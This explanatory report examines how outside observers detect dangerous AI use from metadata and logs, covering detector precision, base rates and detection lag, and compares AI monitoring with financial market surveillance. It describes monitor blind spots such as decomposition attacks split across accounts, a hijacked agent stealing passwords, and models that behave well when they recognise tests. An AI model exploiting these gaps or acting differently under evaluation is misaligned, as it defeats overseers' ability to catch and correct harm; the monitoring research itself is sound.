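# What outside observers can detect about dangerous AI use without internal access

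## What outside observers see and how detection is measured

Black-box observation of AI means watching a system's inputs and outputs, or its effects, without seeing its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its internal activity or its developer's records. Most people with an interest in dangerous AI are in this position, including those at banks, internet providers, foreign governments and police forces. They may have a record of network traffic, a web server's log, an electricity reading or a customer who has lost money, and they have to work out from this what somebody did with AI.

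Outside observers may be looking for any of three things. The first is misuse, in which a person or group uses an AI system to cause serious harm, such as an intrusion, fraud or weapons work. The second is an AI agent misbehaving without its user wanting it to. An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, running code or sending messages. The third is a covert capability gain, an increase in what an AI system or its owner can do that outsiders do not know about. In each case the harmful activity is rare and looks much like the harmless activity around it, which is the main reason detection from outside is hard.

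### Who is watching

A network operator, such as an internet provider, an employer or a café that offers wifi, cannot read what a user and a chatbot write to each other, because the traffic is encrypted. It can still see the metadata, meaning the facts about a communication other than its content. TLS, the standard encryption of the web, adds only a constant to the length of each message, so the operator can record the size and timing of every piece of a reply as it streams to the user (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). The operator normally also learns the name of the service, which is sent unencrypted when a connection opens. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), an internet standard from March 2026, describes a way to encrypt the name. Server addresses and unencrypted look-ups can still reveal it, but where one provider hosts many sites at the same address,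 the operator may learn only the provider.

The company that runs an AI service sees much more. It has the full requests and replies, knows which account sent them, and can compare accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares accounts, because an attacker can divide a harmful job among many of them so that each conversation looks innocent. This kind of monitoring uses the company's private account data but does not look inside the model. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make the same distinction. Their black-box monitors may read the whole record of a session, including the agent's use of tools, but not the activity inside the model.

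How far back a service can look depends partly on its contracts with customers. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, replies and the outputs of its classifiers. Approved customers can exclude their content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse patterns across related interactions without retaining the data. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the one exception for zero-retention customers is that the company keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, the service has nothing to log, so Ansari's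 *Beyond Training* (2026) treats local use as a gap in what commercial providers can cover. Complete records do not guarantee detection either. Financial market supervisors have every trade on file but still have a poor record of catching abuse.

Website operators can see what an AI agent does on their own site, but not the instructions its user gave it or anything it does elsewhere. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a site that logged each visitor's internet address, request timing, encrypted connection settings and browser headers, as well as clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Using these records, they could tell six agent programs apart.

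A tester who queries a model can choose what evidence to collect instead of waiting for it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain that white-box access, to the weights and internal activations, would also let the tester attack the model more strongly, interpret it more closely and train it further. Access to the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results would help the tester target tests better. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) agrees that querying is the weakest form of access to a trained model, but calls it the minimum an auditor should have, because the answers are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible because a dangerous answer shows that the model can give it, while a harmless answer doesn't show how the model would respond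 to other questions.

An inspector with a power meter at a data centre sees only how much power is drawn over time. This might be enough to detect training, which changes a model's weights to improve it, if training draws power in a different pattern from inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that five loads that were not training, including inference requests sent in regular bursts, all scored as training.

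Investigators of a fraud or a break-in may see only the harm. Because they start with a victim, they know that something bad happened, but they may be unable to tell whether AI played a part. They also arrive after the harm is done, and they can't tell what share of all cases they are seeing because they don't know how many went unnoticed.

### What a detector detects

Most detectors test for only one of three things: whether somebody is using AI, what they are using it for, or whether that use is dangerous. People often treat a detector as a test of all three, but evidence that it works well for one is not evidence about the others.

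Software that recognises AI-generated images flags a birthday card and a forged passport alike. The fingerprints that Kang and colleagues collected identify the agent program but not what it is being used for. McDonald and Bar Or come closer to detecting purpose, since they try to infer the topic of an encrypted conversation. Their target topic was the legality of money laundering, which they represented with a hundred phrasings of the question of whether it is against the law. A law student or a novelist might well ask that, but a professional launderer has little need to, so a network operator with a perfect detector for this topic would still know almost nothing about who was laundering money.

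Somebody must first decide which uses count as dangerous. Brown and colleagues had their monitor treat exploit tasks from hacking competitions as forbidden because this gave them something realistic to test, and they say they are not claiming that services should refuse such tasks. Pramod and colleagues observe that any written policy is incomplete because nobody can list every harmful intention in advance. They also study decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that are each innocuous. A detector that judges one request at a time will miss these attacks, because the requests are dangerous only in combination.

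Confusing whether a visitor is an AI agent with whether it is harmful can produce many false alarms. Suppose a website recognises AI agents without error, and one agent visit in 10,000 is harmful. If the operator treats every agent visit as a warning of harm, 9,999 of every 10,000 warnings are wrong.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Five measures describe a detector at work:

- The base rate, b, is the share of all observed cases that are in fact harmful.
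- Recall, r, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.
- Detection lag is the time, or the number of harmful steps, between the start of an activity and its discovery.

A laboratory can measure recall and the false-positive rate on cases whose nature it already knows. Whoever has to act on an alarm needs precision, which depends on the base rate as well. The connection is Bayes' rule: the probability that a flagged case is harmful equals the probability that a case is both harmful and flagged, divided by the probability that the detector flags a case at all. Of all cases, a share b × r is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged. Hence

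precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If 100 of an AI service's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one in 112 flagged sessions will be harmful. For half of them to be harmful, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in about 11,000 harmless sessions.

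| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

A detector with perfect recall would catch all 100 harmful sessions, but at the original false-positive rate its precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

The alarm still has some value because it multiplies the odds of harm by r/f, which is 90 here, raising them from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. Those odds are still low, so the alarm may justify an automatic second check that uses few resources, but it could never justify closing an account.

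This arithmetic has been familiar in computer security since 2000, when Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be true. Axelsson also cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, though nobody had run the experiment with security staff. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited the argument and concluded that the field still had no clear idea of how low the false alarm rate has to be.

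A "false alarm rate" can mean the share of harmless cases that are flagged or the share of alarms that are false, and a reader cannot interpret the figure without knowing which. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, a guide to watching how customers use an AI service, mentions false-positive rates of "often 20-40%" in anomaly detection (flagging activity that departs from a record of normal activity), but cites no source. If this is the share of harmless cases flagged, a million harmless sessions would yield 200,000 to 400,000 false alarms. If it is the share of alarms that are false, precision would be 60 to 80%, which would be excellent.

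Benchmarks add a further distortion because their makers fill them with attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that had come under an attacker's control or behaved abnormally. Where test sets mixed harmful and harmless cases, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The researchers then tested their own detector, which scored 0.879 on a common measure, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case. That measure does not depend on how common attacks are. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. On a test set divided evenly between attacks and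 harmless sessions, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of roughly 80%. Precision also varied between 3.9% and 11.7% when the researchers changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

The best choice of detector can depend on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is more than nine times as high.

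An observer who cannot improve the detector can sometimes raise the base rate by looking in fewer places. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions. If 1% are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 47.6%. If 0.1% are attacks, the false-positive rate must be ten times lower to reach the same precision. The paper recommends checking at high-stakes points, such as before a large transfer of money, and reporting precision over a range of base rates, since hardly anyone knows the true rate.

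Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall while holding the false-positive rate below 10%. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but it is a poor guide to running one, because a 10% rate would produce almost 100,000 false alarms in the million-session example.

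### Detection lag

A detector can have high recall and still be too slow to prevent harm. Brown and colleagues measure time-to-detect as the number of turns an attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. The score is zero if the monitor catches the first harmful turn. If it misses the campaign altogether, the score is the campaign's full length, so missed campaigns still count in the average.

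Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each session, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one session, an agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people out of their passwords, collects the passwords, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be correct but too late to be useful, and an alarm at message 1 would be premature because it would stop the work before the agent had done anything wrong. Both count as detections under ordinary recall. In half of the sessions in which a planted instruction hijacked the agent, the window lasted only two messages or fewer.

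For the other observers the unit is more often days or months, and the start of the activity may itself be unknown.

### Repeated looks

A single look may miss, but observers usually get more than one. If each look has an independent chance r of catching a harmful activity, all n looks miss it with probability (1 − r)^n, and at least one catches it with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

A detector with a recall of only 10% per look catches 88% of offenders over twenty looks. This is the strongest reason for optimism about weak detectors, because a persistent offender has to evade detection every time.

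Innocent accounts also go through twenty looks, so the same calculation applies to them with the false-positive rate f in place of the detection rate r. If f is 1%, the detector flags 18% of them at least once. If 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are harmful, one look flags 10 harmful accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. Twenty looks flag 88 harmful accounts and about 182,000 innocent ones, so precision, the share of flagged accounts that are harmful, drops from 0.1% to less than 0.05%.

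Observers can reduce false alarms by acting only after several alarms. If the earlier detector (90% recall, 1% false positives) must raise an alarm on two independent checks, recall falls to 81% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, which leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones. Requiring a third alarm leaves 73 true alarms and one false one. Waiting for more alarms delays the response, and the harm may continue in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the choice as a problem of how long to wait, because acting on every signal is costly when hackers are a small part of the user population, while ignoring the signals makes the system pointless.

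These results all assume that alarms are independent. A security researcher whose ordinary work resembles hacking will trigger the detector repeatedly for the same reason. If half of the harmless cases that raised a first alarm also raise a second, the two-alarm rule leaves about 5,000 false alarms instead of 100, and precision is 1.6% instead of 45%. Dependence also lowers recall. An average detection rate of 10% per look might mean that every offender has a 10% chance of being caught each time. It might equally mean that a careless tenth of offenders are caught on the first look and the rest never are, in which case twenty looks catch no more offenders than one.

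### When nothing turns up

When an observer looks many times and finds nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often the event could be happening. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to surgeons' reports of operations without complications. When nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is 3/n. A tester who asks a model 300 questions and gets no harmful answer can exclude, with 95% confidence, a rate above 1% for questions of that kind. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 questions.

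The rule of three applies to detectors as well as to the things they look for. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a newborn, Casey, who tested positive for a disorder that affects 1 baby in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 babies without a false positive. By the rule, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 13,000, which put the chance that Casey was ill anywhere from 100% down to 1.7%. The researchers added a judgement about how reliable such tests usually are and estimated the chance at 5.3%, and Casey turned out to be healthy. In the million-session example, an AI service that wants evidence for a false-positive rate as low as 0.009% would have to run its detector without a false alarm on about 33,000 sessions known to be harmless.

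A report of "no events" also covers only the events that somebody noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) advises reviewers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for adverse effects before relying on a report of zero. If an observer detects only a share r of events (the observer's recall) and finds none in n cases, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/(n × r). With 3,000 such cases, 10% recall excludes only rates above 1%, while perfect recall would exclude rates above 0.1%.

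Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean result, one with no harmful answers, should move someone who is weighing a given rate of harm against half that rate. It should move them a good deal when the harm is common. At a rate of 1%, a clean result from 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer among them. Clean results are much weaker evidence about rare harms, and below a rate of about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. More discriminating probes are a better use of effort. If a procedure draws harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one attempt that draws no harm provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

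These bounds also assume independent trials, and published results often leave it unclear how many there were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares how developers report their safety tests. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed thirty attempts at each. Neither number can be used as a count of independent trials. A 0% reported without a denominator may have been rounded down, so the count itself may not have been zero. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests and behaves well during them. Kaur notes that all its answers then come from one decision, so asking more questions provides no information beyond what that decision reveals.

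## What financial market surveillance catches and misses

Regulators have watched share trading for decades, with better records than almost anyone who watches AI, and economists have tried to estimate how much misconduct they miss. The two most relevant offences are insider trading, which means trading on important information that the public does not yet have, and market manipulation, which means trading to distort a price. Both resemble dangerous uses of AI because the individual act usually looks innocent. For example, anyone may buy shares in a company the week before a takeover bid, unless they know that the bid is coming.

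### From trades to prosecutions

Surveillance starts with the brokers and banks that handle orders. UK law requires them to look for possible market abuse and report it to the regulator in a suspicious transaction and order report. According to *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, software that looks for insider trading often relies on a large price move, the release of price-sensitive news, or both. A trade is worth reviewing if it came shortly before such an event and profited from it.

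Regulators run similar software over whole markets. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) describes SONAR, a system at the American brokerage regulator FINRA that matches unusual prices and volumes with company filings. Exchanges also report what they notice to regulators. In the second half of 2014, the Australian exchange ASX sent 14 referrals to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC).

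An alert then goes to an analyst, who looks for an innocent explanation. ASIC's analysts consult the media, internet chat sites, brokers' research and the brokers themselves (ASIC, 2015). If none of these explains the trade, ASIC may open an enquiry, and it can compel brokers, companies and clients to hand over information. Matters that still look suspicious go to an enforcement team, and some of those go to court. Proving a case there is hard because a pattern of trades does not show what the trader knew. *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) notes that a conviction often requires wiretaps or other hard evidence.

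### How many alerts lead anywhere

ASIC has published counts for each stage of this process. ASIC (2011) and ASIC (2012) cover two earlier half-years, and the proportions changed little by 2014.

| Period | Alerts | Enquiries | Referrals to enforcement | Alerts per referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2011 | 23,494 | 121 | 35 | 671 |
| January–June 2012 | 22,225 | 114 | 36 | 617 |
| January–June 2014 | 17,091 | 122 | 21 | 814 |
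| July–December 2014 | 19,375 | 112 | 36 | 538 |

There were roughly 500 to 800 alerts for every matter that ASIC thought worth a formal investigation. This ratio is only a rough guide to the alerts' precision. It may understate precision, because several alerts can feed into one enquiry. It may also overstate it, because some enquiries began with a tip, a broker's report or a referral from another team. Some dismissed alerts may also have been correct, if the analyst wrongly accepted an innocent explanation for an illegal trade.

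ASIC wastes much less effort at later stages. It referred about one matter to enforcement for every three enquiries. It referred more than 20% of the suspicious activity reports that brokers sent, about a hundred times the ratio for raw alerts. Brokers know their clients and can discard trades they can explain before reporting anything.

Canadian figures give some idea of what happens after that. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which supervises the country's brokers, conducted 176 investigations in its 2025 financial year and referred 34% of them for prosecution, according to *Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization Releases 2025 Enforcement Report* (2025). It reviewed 4,127 complaints that year. The following year it reviewed 6,692 complaints and completed 151 investigations. These totals cover every kind of misconduct by brokers, and the complaints come from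 the public and whistleblowers as well as surveillance staff, so they are not comparable with ASIC's alerts. Market abuse is a small part of the caseload. The law firm BLG (2026) counts 86 market cases that CIRO passed to Canada's securities regulators in the 2026 financial year, including 32 for manipulation and nine for insider trading.

A process that filters out so many alerts is workable because its first stages take little effort. ASIC's analysts had to clear about 19,000 alerts in six months, or roughly 150 per working day.

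### Faults that nobody noticed

The counts above assume that the software is examining all the trades. *Market Watch 79* describes three unnamed firms where it was not.

Firm C let some clients connect directly to an exchange. A separate data feed recorded their orders, and the firm believed that this feed went into its surveillance system every day. It did not, so nobody monitored that trading for abuse for several years. The firm's other business still produced alerts during that time, and the FCA thinks this may have falsely reassured the firm.

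Firm A's software could raise an insider-trading alert only if a large price move and a news story both occurred. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the firm received no such alerts for more than three years. It discovered the fault when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had never reported.

Firm B had written its own software to monitor corporate bonds. Because of a coding mistake, a client's trade could trigger an alert only if the firm also traded the same bond on the day its price moved. This made no difference for popular bonds, which the firm traded every day. But if a client bought a rarely traded bond and the price jumped two days later, there was often no alert. The software still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, so the firm had no reason to doubt it. Compliance staff found the mistake only after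 traders raised a concern about a particular deal that had produced no alert.

Faults like these lower recall without affecting the alerts that do arrive. Suppose 30% of trades never reach the detector, and it catches 90% of the abuse in the rest. If abuse is spread evenly across trades, overall recall is 63%. Precision stays the same, so an operator who judges the system by the quality of its alerts can't tell that recall has fallen.

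The FCA also reviewed how nine investment banks tested the software they use to detect front running, in which a trader who knows of a client's large order trades ahead of it. Most ran some test every year, but about half concentrated on whether the alert thresholds were set at the right level. Adjusting a threshold would not have revealed a missing feed. A more direct test is to enter an invented suspicious trade where real orders arrive and check that it triggers an alert. This test would have exposed the faults at Firms A and C, and the fault at Firm B if the tester had chosen a rarely traded bond.

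### Estimating what regulators miss

Prosecutions are a poor guide to how much insider trading there is. If prosecutions double, insider trading may have increased, or regulators may have become better at catching it. The economist Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation in 1990 to try to separate these two effects. Researchers have since used it to study tax evasion, corporate fraud and safety violations at nuclear plants.

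The method starts from a product. Let V be the probability that insider trading takes place before a company announcement, and D the probability that regulators detect and prosecute it if it does. Then

probability of a prosecution = V × D

A prosecution rate of 2% could mean that 20% of announcements involve insider trading and regulators catch a tenth of it, or that 4% do and regulators catch half. To tell which, a researcher needs some variables that affect only whether people trade illegally and others that affect only whether they are caught. Patel and Putniņš assumed that people are more likely to trade illegally when a share is easy to buy in quantity and when the secret is valuable, and that neither fact changes their chance of being caught. They assumed that regulators are more likely to catch them when budgets are larger, when prosecutions are frequent in the following year, and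 when the share's price or volume behaved oddly just before the announcement. Traders would not know these things when deciding whether to break the law. Patel and Putniņš let some other variables, such as company size, affect both.

Each probability follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1:

V = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₁x₁)) and D = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₂x₂))

x₁ and x₂ are the two sets of variables, and β₁ and β₂ are the weights to be estimated. A computer searches for the weights that make the observed record most probable. It does this by maximising a sum to which each announcement with a prosecution adds log(V × D) and each announcement without one adds log(1 − V × D), since either there was no offence or nobody prosecuted it. In the model, every prosecution is for a real offence.

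Patel and Putniņš collected American insider-trading cases filed between 2000 and 2017 and matched them with company announcements from 1996 to 2016. Regulators had prosecuted insider trading before 365 of 6,712 takeover announcements and 88 of 162,677 quarterly earnings announcements. Patel and Putniņš used their model to estimate that insider trading actually occurred before 19.76% of takeover announcements and 5.07% of earnings announcements. The estimated average probability of detection was 13.75% for takeovers and 14.26% for earnings, the basis for their figure of roughly 15%.

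The paper also states that insider trading is at least four times as common as prosecutions for it. This seems inconsistent with a detection rate of 15%, which would make it about seven times as common. The factor of four comes from dividing the estimated rate of insider trading in takeovers (19.76%) by the actual prosecution rate (5.44%), which gives 3.6 and implies that regulators caught 28% of offences. The 15% figure is the detection probability averaged over all takeovers, including the many where an offence was unlikely. The model also predicts prosecutions in only 3–4% of takeovers, below the actual 5.44%. For takeovers, the results therefore support a detection rate between one in seven and a little over one in four.

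The earnings figures cannot be reconciled in this way. If 5.07% of the announcements involved insider trading, there were about 8,200 offences, and the 88 prosecutions amount to 1% of them, not 14%. If regulators caught 14%, only about one announcement in 260 involved insider trading, not one in twenty. Patel and Putniņš call the model well calibrated here because the predicted and actual prosecution rates are both below 1%, but multiplying their averages of 5.07% and 14% gives a rate 13 times the actual one. A likely cause is that, to keep the computation manageable, they made prosecuted cases 10% of each sample, when the true share was 0.05%. The paper describes no correction for this. The same procedure distorts the takeover data much less, because the true share there was 5.44%.

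### Testing the assumptions

Even with ideal data, variables that affect only V or only D are not quite enough. Suppose that prosecution rates vary with how heavily a share is traded, which affects only offending, and with the regulator's budget, which affects only detection:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Thinly traded shares | 1% | 2% |
| Heavily traded shares | 2% | 4% |

Offending is evidently twice as common in heavily traded shares, and a large budget doubles detection. But offending rates of 10% and 20% with detection rates of 10% and 20% produce this table, and so do offending rates of 5% and 10% with detection rates of 20% and 40%. The variables determine the ratios between the rates but not the absolute rates, unless detection is known to be certain in some group. Patel and Putniņš get their absolute rates from the shape of the logistic curve, which rises steeply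 while a probability is small and flattens as it nears 1. A different curve could give different rates. They re-estimated the model many times with variables removed, added or redefined, and the averages barely changed, but they used the same curve every time. In one group of these tests, the confidence interval for detection in takeovers ran from 12% to 35%.

Some of the variables that the model treats as affecting only detection may also reflect how much offending takes place. Insider trading can itself raise a share's price and trading volume before an announcement, so a jump in volume can be partly a sign that an offence took place. Frequent prosecutions in the following year may likewise reflect an increase in offending this year.

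Patel and Putniņš ran two checks on their estimates. They first compared the yearly estimates of offending with the number of informal inquiries that the authorities opened, and found correlations of about 0.3. With only 21 years of data, a correlation of that size could easily be a coincidence. They then compared trading before announcements that the model rated as likely to involve insider trading with trading before other announcements. For earnings, the suspect announcements had more unusual volume, as expected. For takeovers, contrary to expectation, prices rose less over the five days before the suspect announcements (2.79%) than before the others (4.59%). The suspect targets were smaller companies, and Patel and Putniņš suggest that this explains the result. They may be right, but the takeover result still gives their estimates little support.

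Other research suggests that regulators miss a good deal. Augustin and colleagues studied options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price and which multiply the profit from a correct guess. Option volume was abnormally high before 467 (25%) of 1,859 American takeovers. Chance alone would produce up to 93 such cases at the statistical threshold they used. They looked for innocent explanations, including news reports, rumours, activity in the share itself and public filings by activist investors, and found none for 236 of these takeovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, had brought cases over 24 of the 236. It had brought cases over 9% of the takeovers with abnormal option volume and 8% of those without, so abnormal volume seems to have made almost no difference to whom it pursued.

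Observers can also detect hidden offending when the risk of prosecution suddenly changes. In October 2009 the authorities arrested Raj Rajaratnam, a hedge-fund manager who later received an 11-year sentence, and began a campaign that produced 93 convictions. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common is Insider Trading?*, Oleg Bondarenko and Dmitriy Muravyev explain that option purchases had strongly predicted share prices until then. Shares in large companies whose options signalled bad news underperformed those with good signals by 0.24% over the following week. The pattern vanished almost immediately after the arrest, and option purchases fell. People who traded on public information had no reason to stop, so much of the earlier predictive power probably came from people with inside information. Bondarenko and Muravyev acknowledge that they have only one event and cannot rule out every other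 cause.

Findings about suspicious trading depend heavily on the measure used. ASIC's review of Australian trading from November 2018 to April 2024 found the country's markets to be among the cleanest in the world, according to Capital Brief's *ASIC to expand monitoring to private markets, considers media leaks measures*. Anomalous accounts averaged 0.56%, with 4.75% of the volume ahead of major announcements. Anomalous accounts and abnormal option volumes do not prove an offence. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) faced the same difficulty when they searched 2.9 million trades by American company insiders for groups who traded at suspiciously similar times. They had no list of known offenders, so they compared their results with synthetic and shuffled data, which can show that a pattern is unlikely to be chance but not that it is criminal.

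Estimated detection rates are far lower for manipulation. Patel and Putniņš cite earlier work by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, which estimated that regulators detect and prosecute only one in 300 cases of closing-price manipulation. That figure also comes from detection-controlled estimation and has the same weaknesses.

### How long a case takes

An alert can arrive on the day of the trade, but a public case takes much longer. Augustin and colleagues found that the SEC took an average of 644 days, about 21 months, to announce its first legal action in a case of illegal options trading. The Conversation put the delay at a little over two years, apparently reporting on an earlier version of the research. The typical trader bought options 11 days before the takeover announcement, so they had made their profit long before the SEC took legal action.

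The average covers only the cases the SEC brought. It leaves out offenders who were never caught, so it looks better than it should. Individual cases can take much longer. Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, traded on inside information in 2016. The SEC charged him in August 2021, and a court entered judgment against him in 2024.

Slow and patchy enforcement can still deter people if the penalty is severe. In the SEC's option cases, the average profit was $1.08 million and the average payment, including returned profits, was $1.89 million. With a 28% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is about $530,000, or about half the profit. The risk of a prison sentence like Rajaratnam's adds to the deterrent.

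Rewards for informants also seem to have helped. The SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2010, and Patel and Putniņš estimate that this roughly tripled the chance of detecting insider trading before earnings announcements and reduced the amount of it. They found no such improvement in detecting insider trading before takeovers.

### Moving to less watched instruments

Panuwat learned that Pfizer was about to acquire his employer, Medivation, and bought options in Incyte, a similar company whose share price was likely to rise on the news. It rose by 8%, and he made $107,066. Lawyers and economists call this kind of trade shadow trading. Surveillance that looks only at trades in the company in the news will miss it.

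In *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* (2025), Enriques, Lee and Romano found no record of anyone enforcing the ban on shadow trading in Europe, though EU and UK law forbids it as firmly as ordinary insider dealing. They searched British enforcement actions up to August 2024 and asked specialists across Europe. Of the 24 who replied, 23 knew of no case, and the other gave no details. The researchers still think shadow trading probably happens in Europe, because American research has found it and the opportunities are similar.

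Industry funds offer an even less conspicuous way to trade on inside information. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a basket of shares that investors can buy and sell like a single share, and many follow one industry. Somebody who knows about a coming takeover can buy a fund that holds the target. Eglīte, Štaermans and colleagues (2023), in *Using ETFs to conceal insider trading*, examined 341 American takeovers where this would have been most profitable, excluding any preceded by rumours. For each takeover, they compared trading volume in up to ten related funds during the five days before the announcement with volume in the preceding weeks. They then used a thousand random draws to test how often chance would produce the same increase. Between 3% and 6% of the funds had abnormal volume that chance did not explain. They estimated that this trading amounted to at least $212 million a year.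 They knew of no prosecution for insider trading in such funds.

This is evidence of trading in a less watched place, but weaker evidence that offenders moved there to escape detection. Nobody has traced the volume to individuals or shown that they used to trade the shares directly. The abnormal trading was more common in 2014–2019 than in 2009–2013, as the funds grew in popularity, so convenience may explain part of the rise. It almost disappeared in 2020 and 2021, the last two years of the data. Eglīte and colleagues connect this with growing attention from regulators, but the SEC did not charge Panuwat until August 2021, after most of that period had passed.

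Insiders who are watched less closely may also profit from their trades. Alpha Architect's *Insider trading by executives below the top* summarises a 2026 paper by Hvide and Nielsen, who studied managers one or more levels below a company's leadership. When these managers bought their employer's shares, they beat the market by 0.68% to 1.01% over the next month and by about 2.5% over six months.

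### What carries over to AI

Market surveillance has four advantages that observers of AI mostly lack. The first is complete records. A regulator can reconstruct who ordered what and when, even years later. Without those records, a case would fail after a lag of 644 days. An AI service that deletes its abuse logs after 30 days, as OpenAI does by default, could not reconstruct the start of a scheme discovered two years after it began.

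Traders also have legal identities, which their brokers know and can be compelled to disclose to ASIC, Australia's market regulator. Since July 2014, Australian brokers have had to attach extra data to their orders so that ASIC can follow individual traders in real time. If a customer of an AI service splits a job among accounts under false names, an analyst can't see the pattern that one person's history would show.

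Reporting duties can reveal when a firm's own surveillance has failed. Firm A learned that its software was broken because the FCA could see the same trades and noticed that a report was missing. Usually nobody outside an AI service holds a copy of its requests and replies. If part of its monitoring failed, the alerts from the rest would falsely reassure the provider, as they did Firm C, and no outsider could ask about the gap.

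Finally, market investigators can start from a public event that moves the price. A takeover announcement gives them a date, a company and the direction of the price change, so they can work backwards to anyone who bought shares shortly before. A break-in or fraud carried out with AI can also give investigators a starting point when the victim notices it. Preparatory work on a weapon, or a secret improvement in a model's abilities, may produce no public event to start from.

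AI services have a considerable advantage over market regulators because they can read what their customers ask for. Unlike a share purchase, a request for help breaking into a hospital's network often includes a statement of its purpose. Services can also refuse a request or suspend an account before the harm is complete.

AI services could also measure their own failures better. Patel and Putniņš had to find variables that affected detection but not offending, and rely on the shape of a curve. An AI service could have people thoroughly review a random sample of sessions. Customers would not know whose sessions were picked, so the review could not influence their behaviour. If the reviewers caught nearly everything in the sample, its offending rate would be a direct estimate of the true rate. The obstacle is how rare harmful sessions are. If one in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have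 to read 30,000 sessions to find about three.

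## What encrypted network traffic reveals about AI use

The companies that carry requests to an AI service see only encrypted packets, the small units in which networks send data. Researchers have found that they can use the size and timing of these packets to infer which model is answering, roughly what a conversation is about, and what kind of agent is running. They have had much less success distinguishing harmful use from harmless use.

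### Why encryption leaves a pattern

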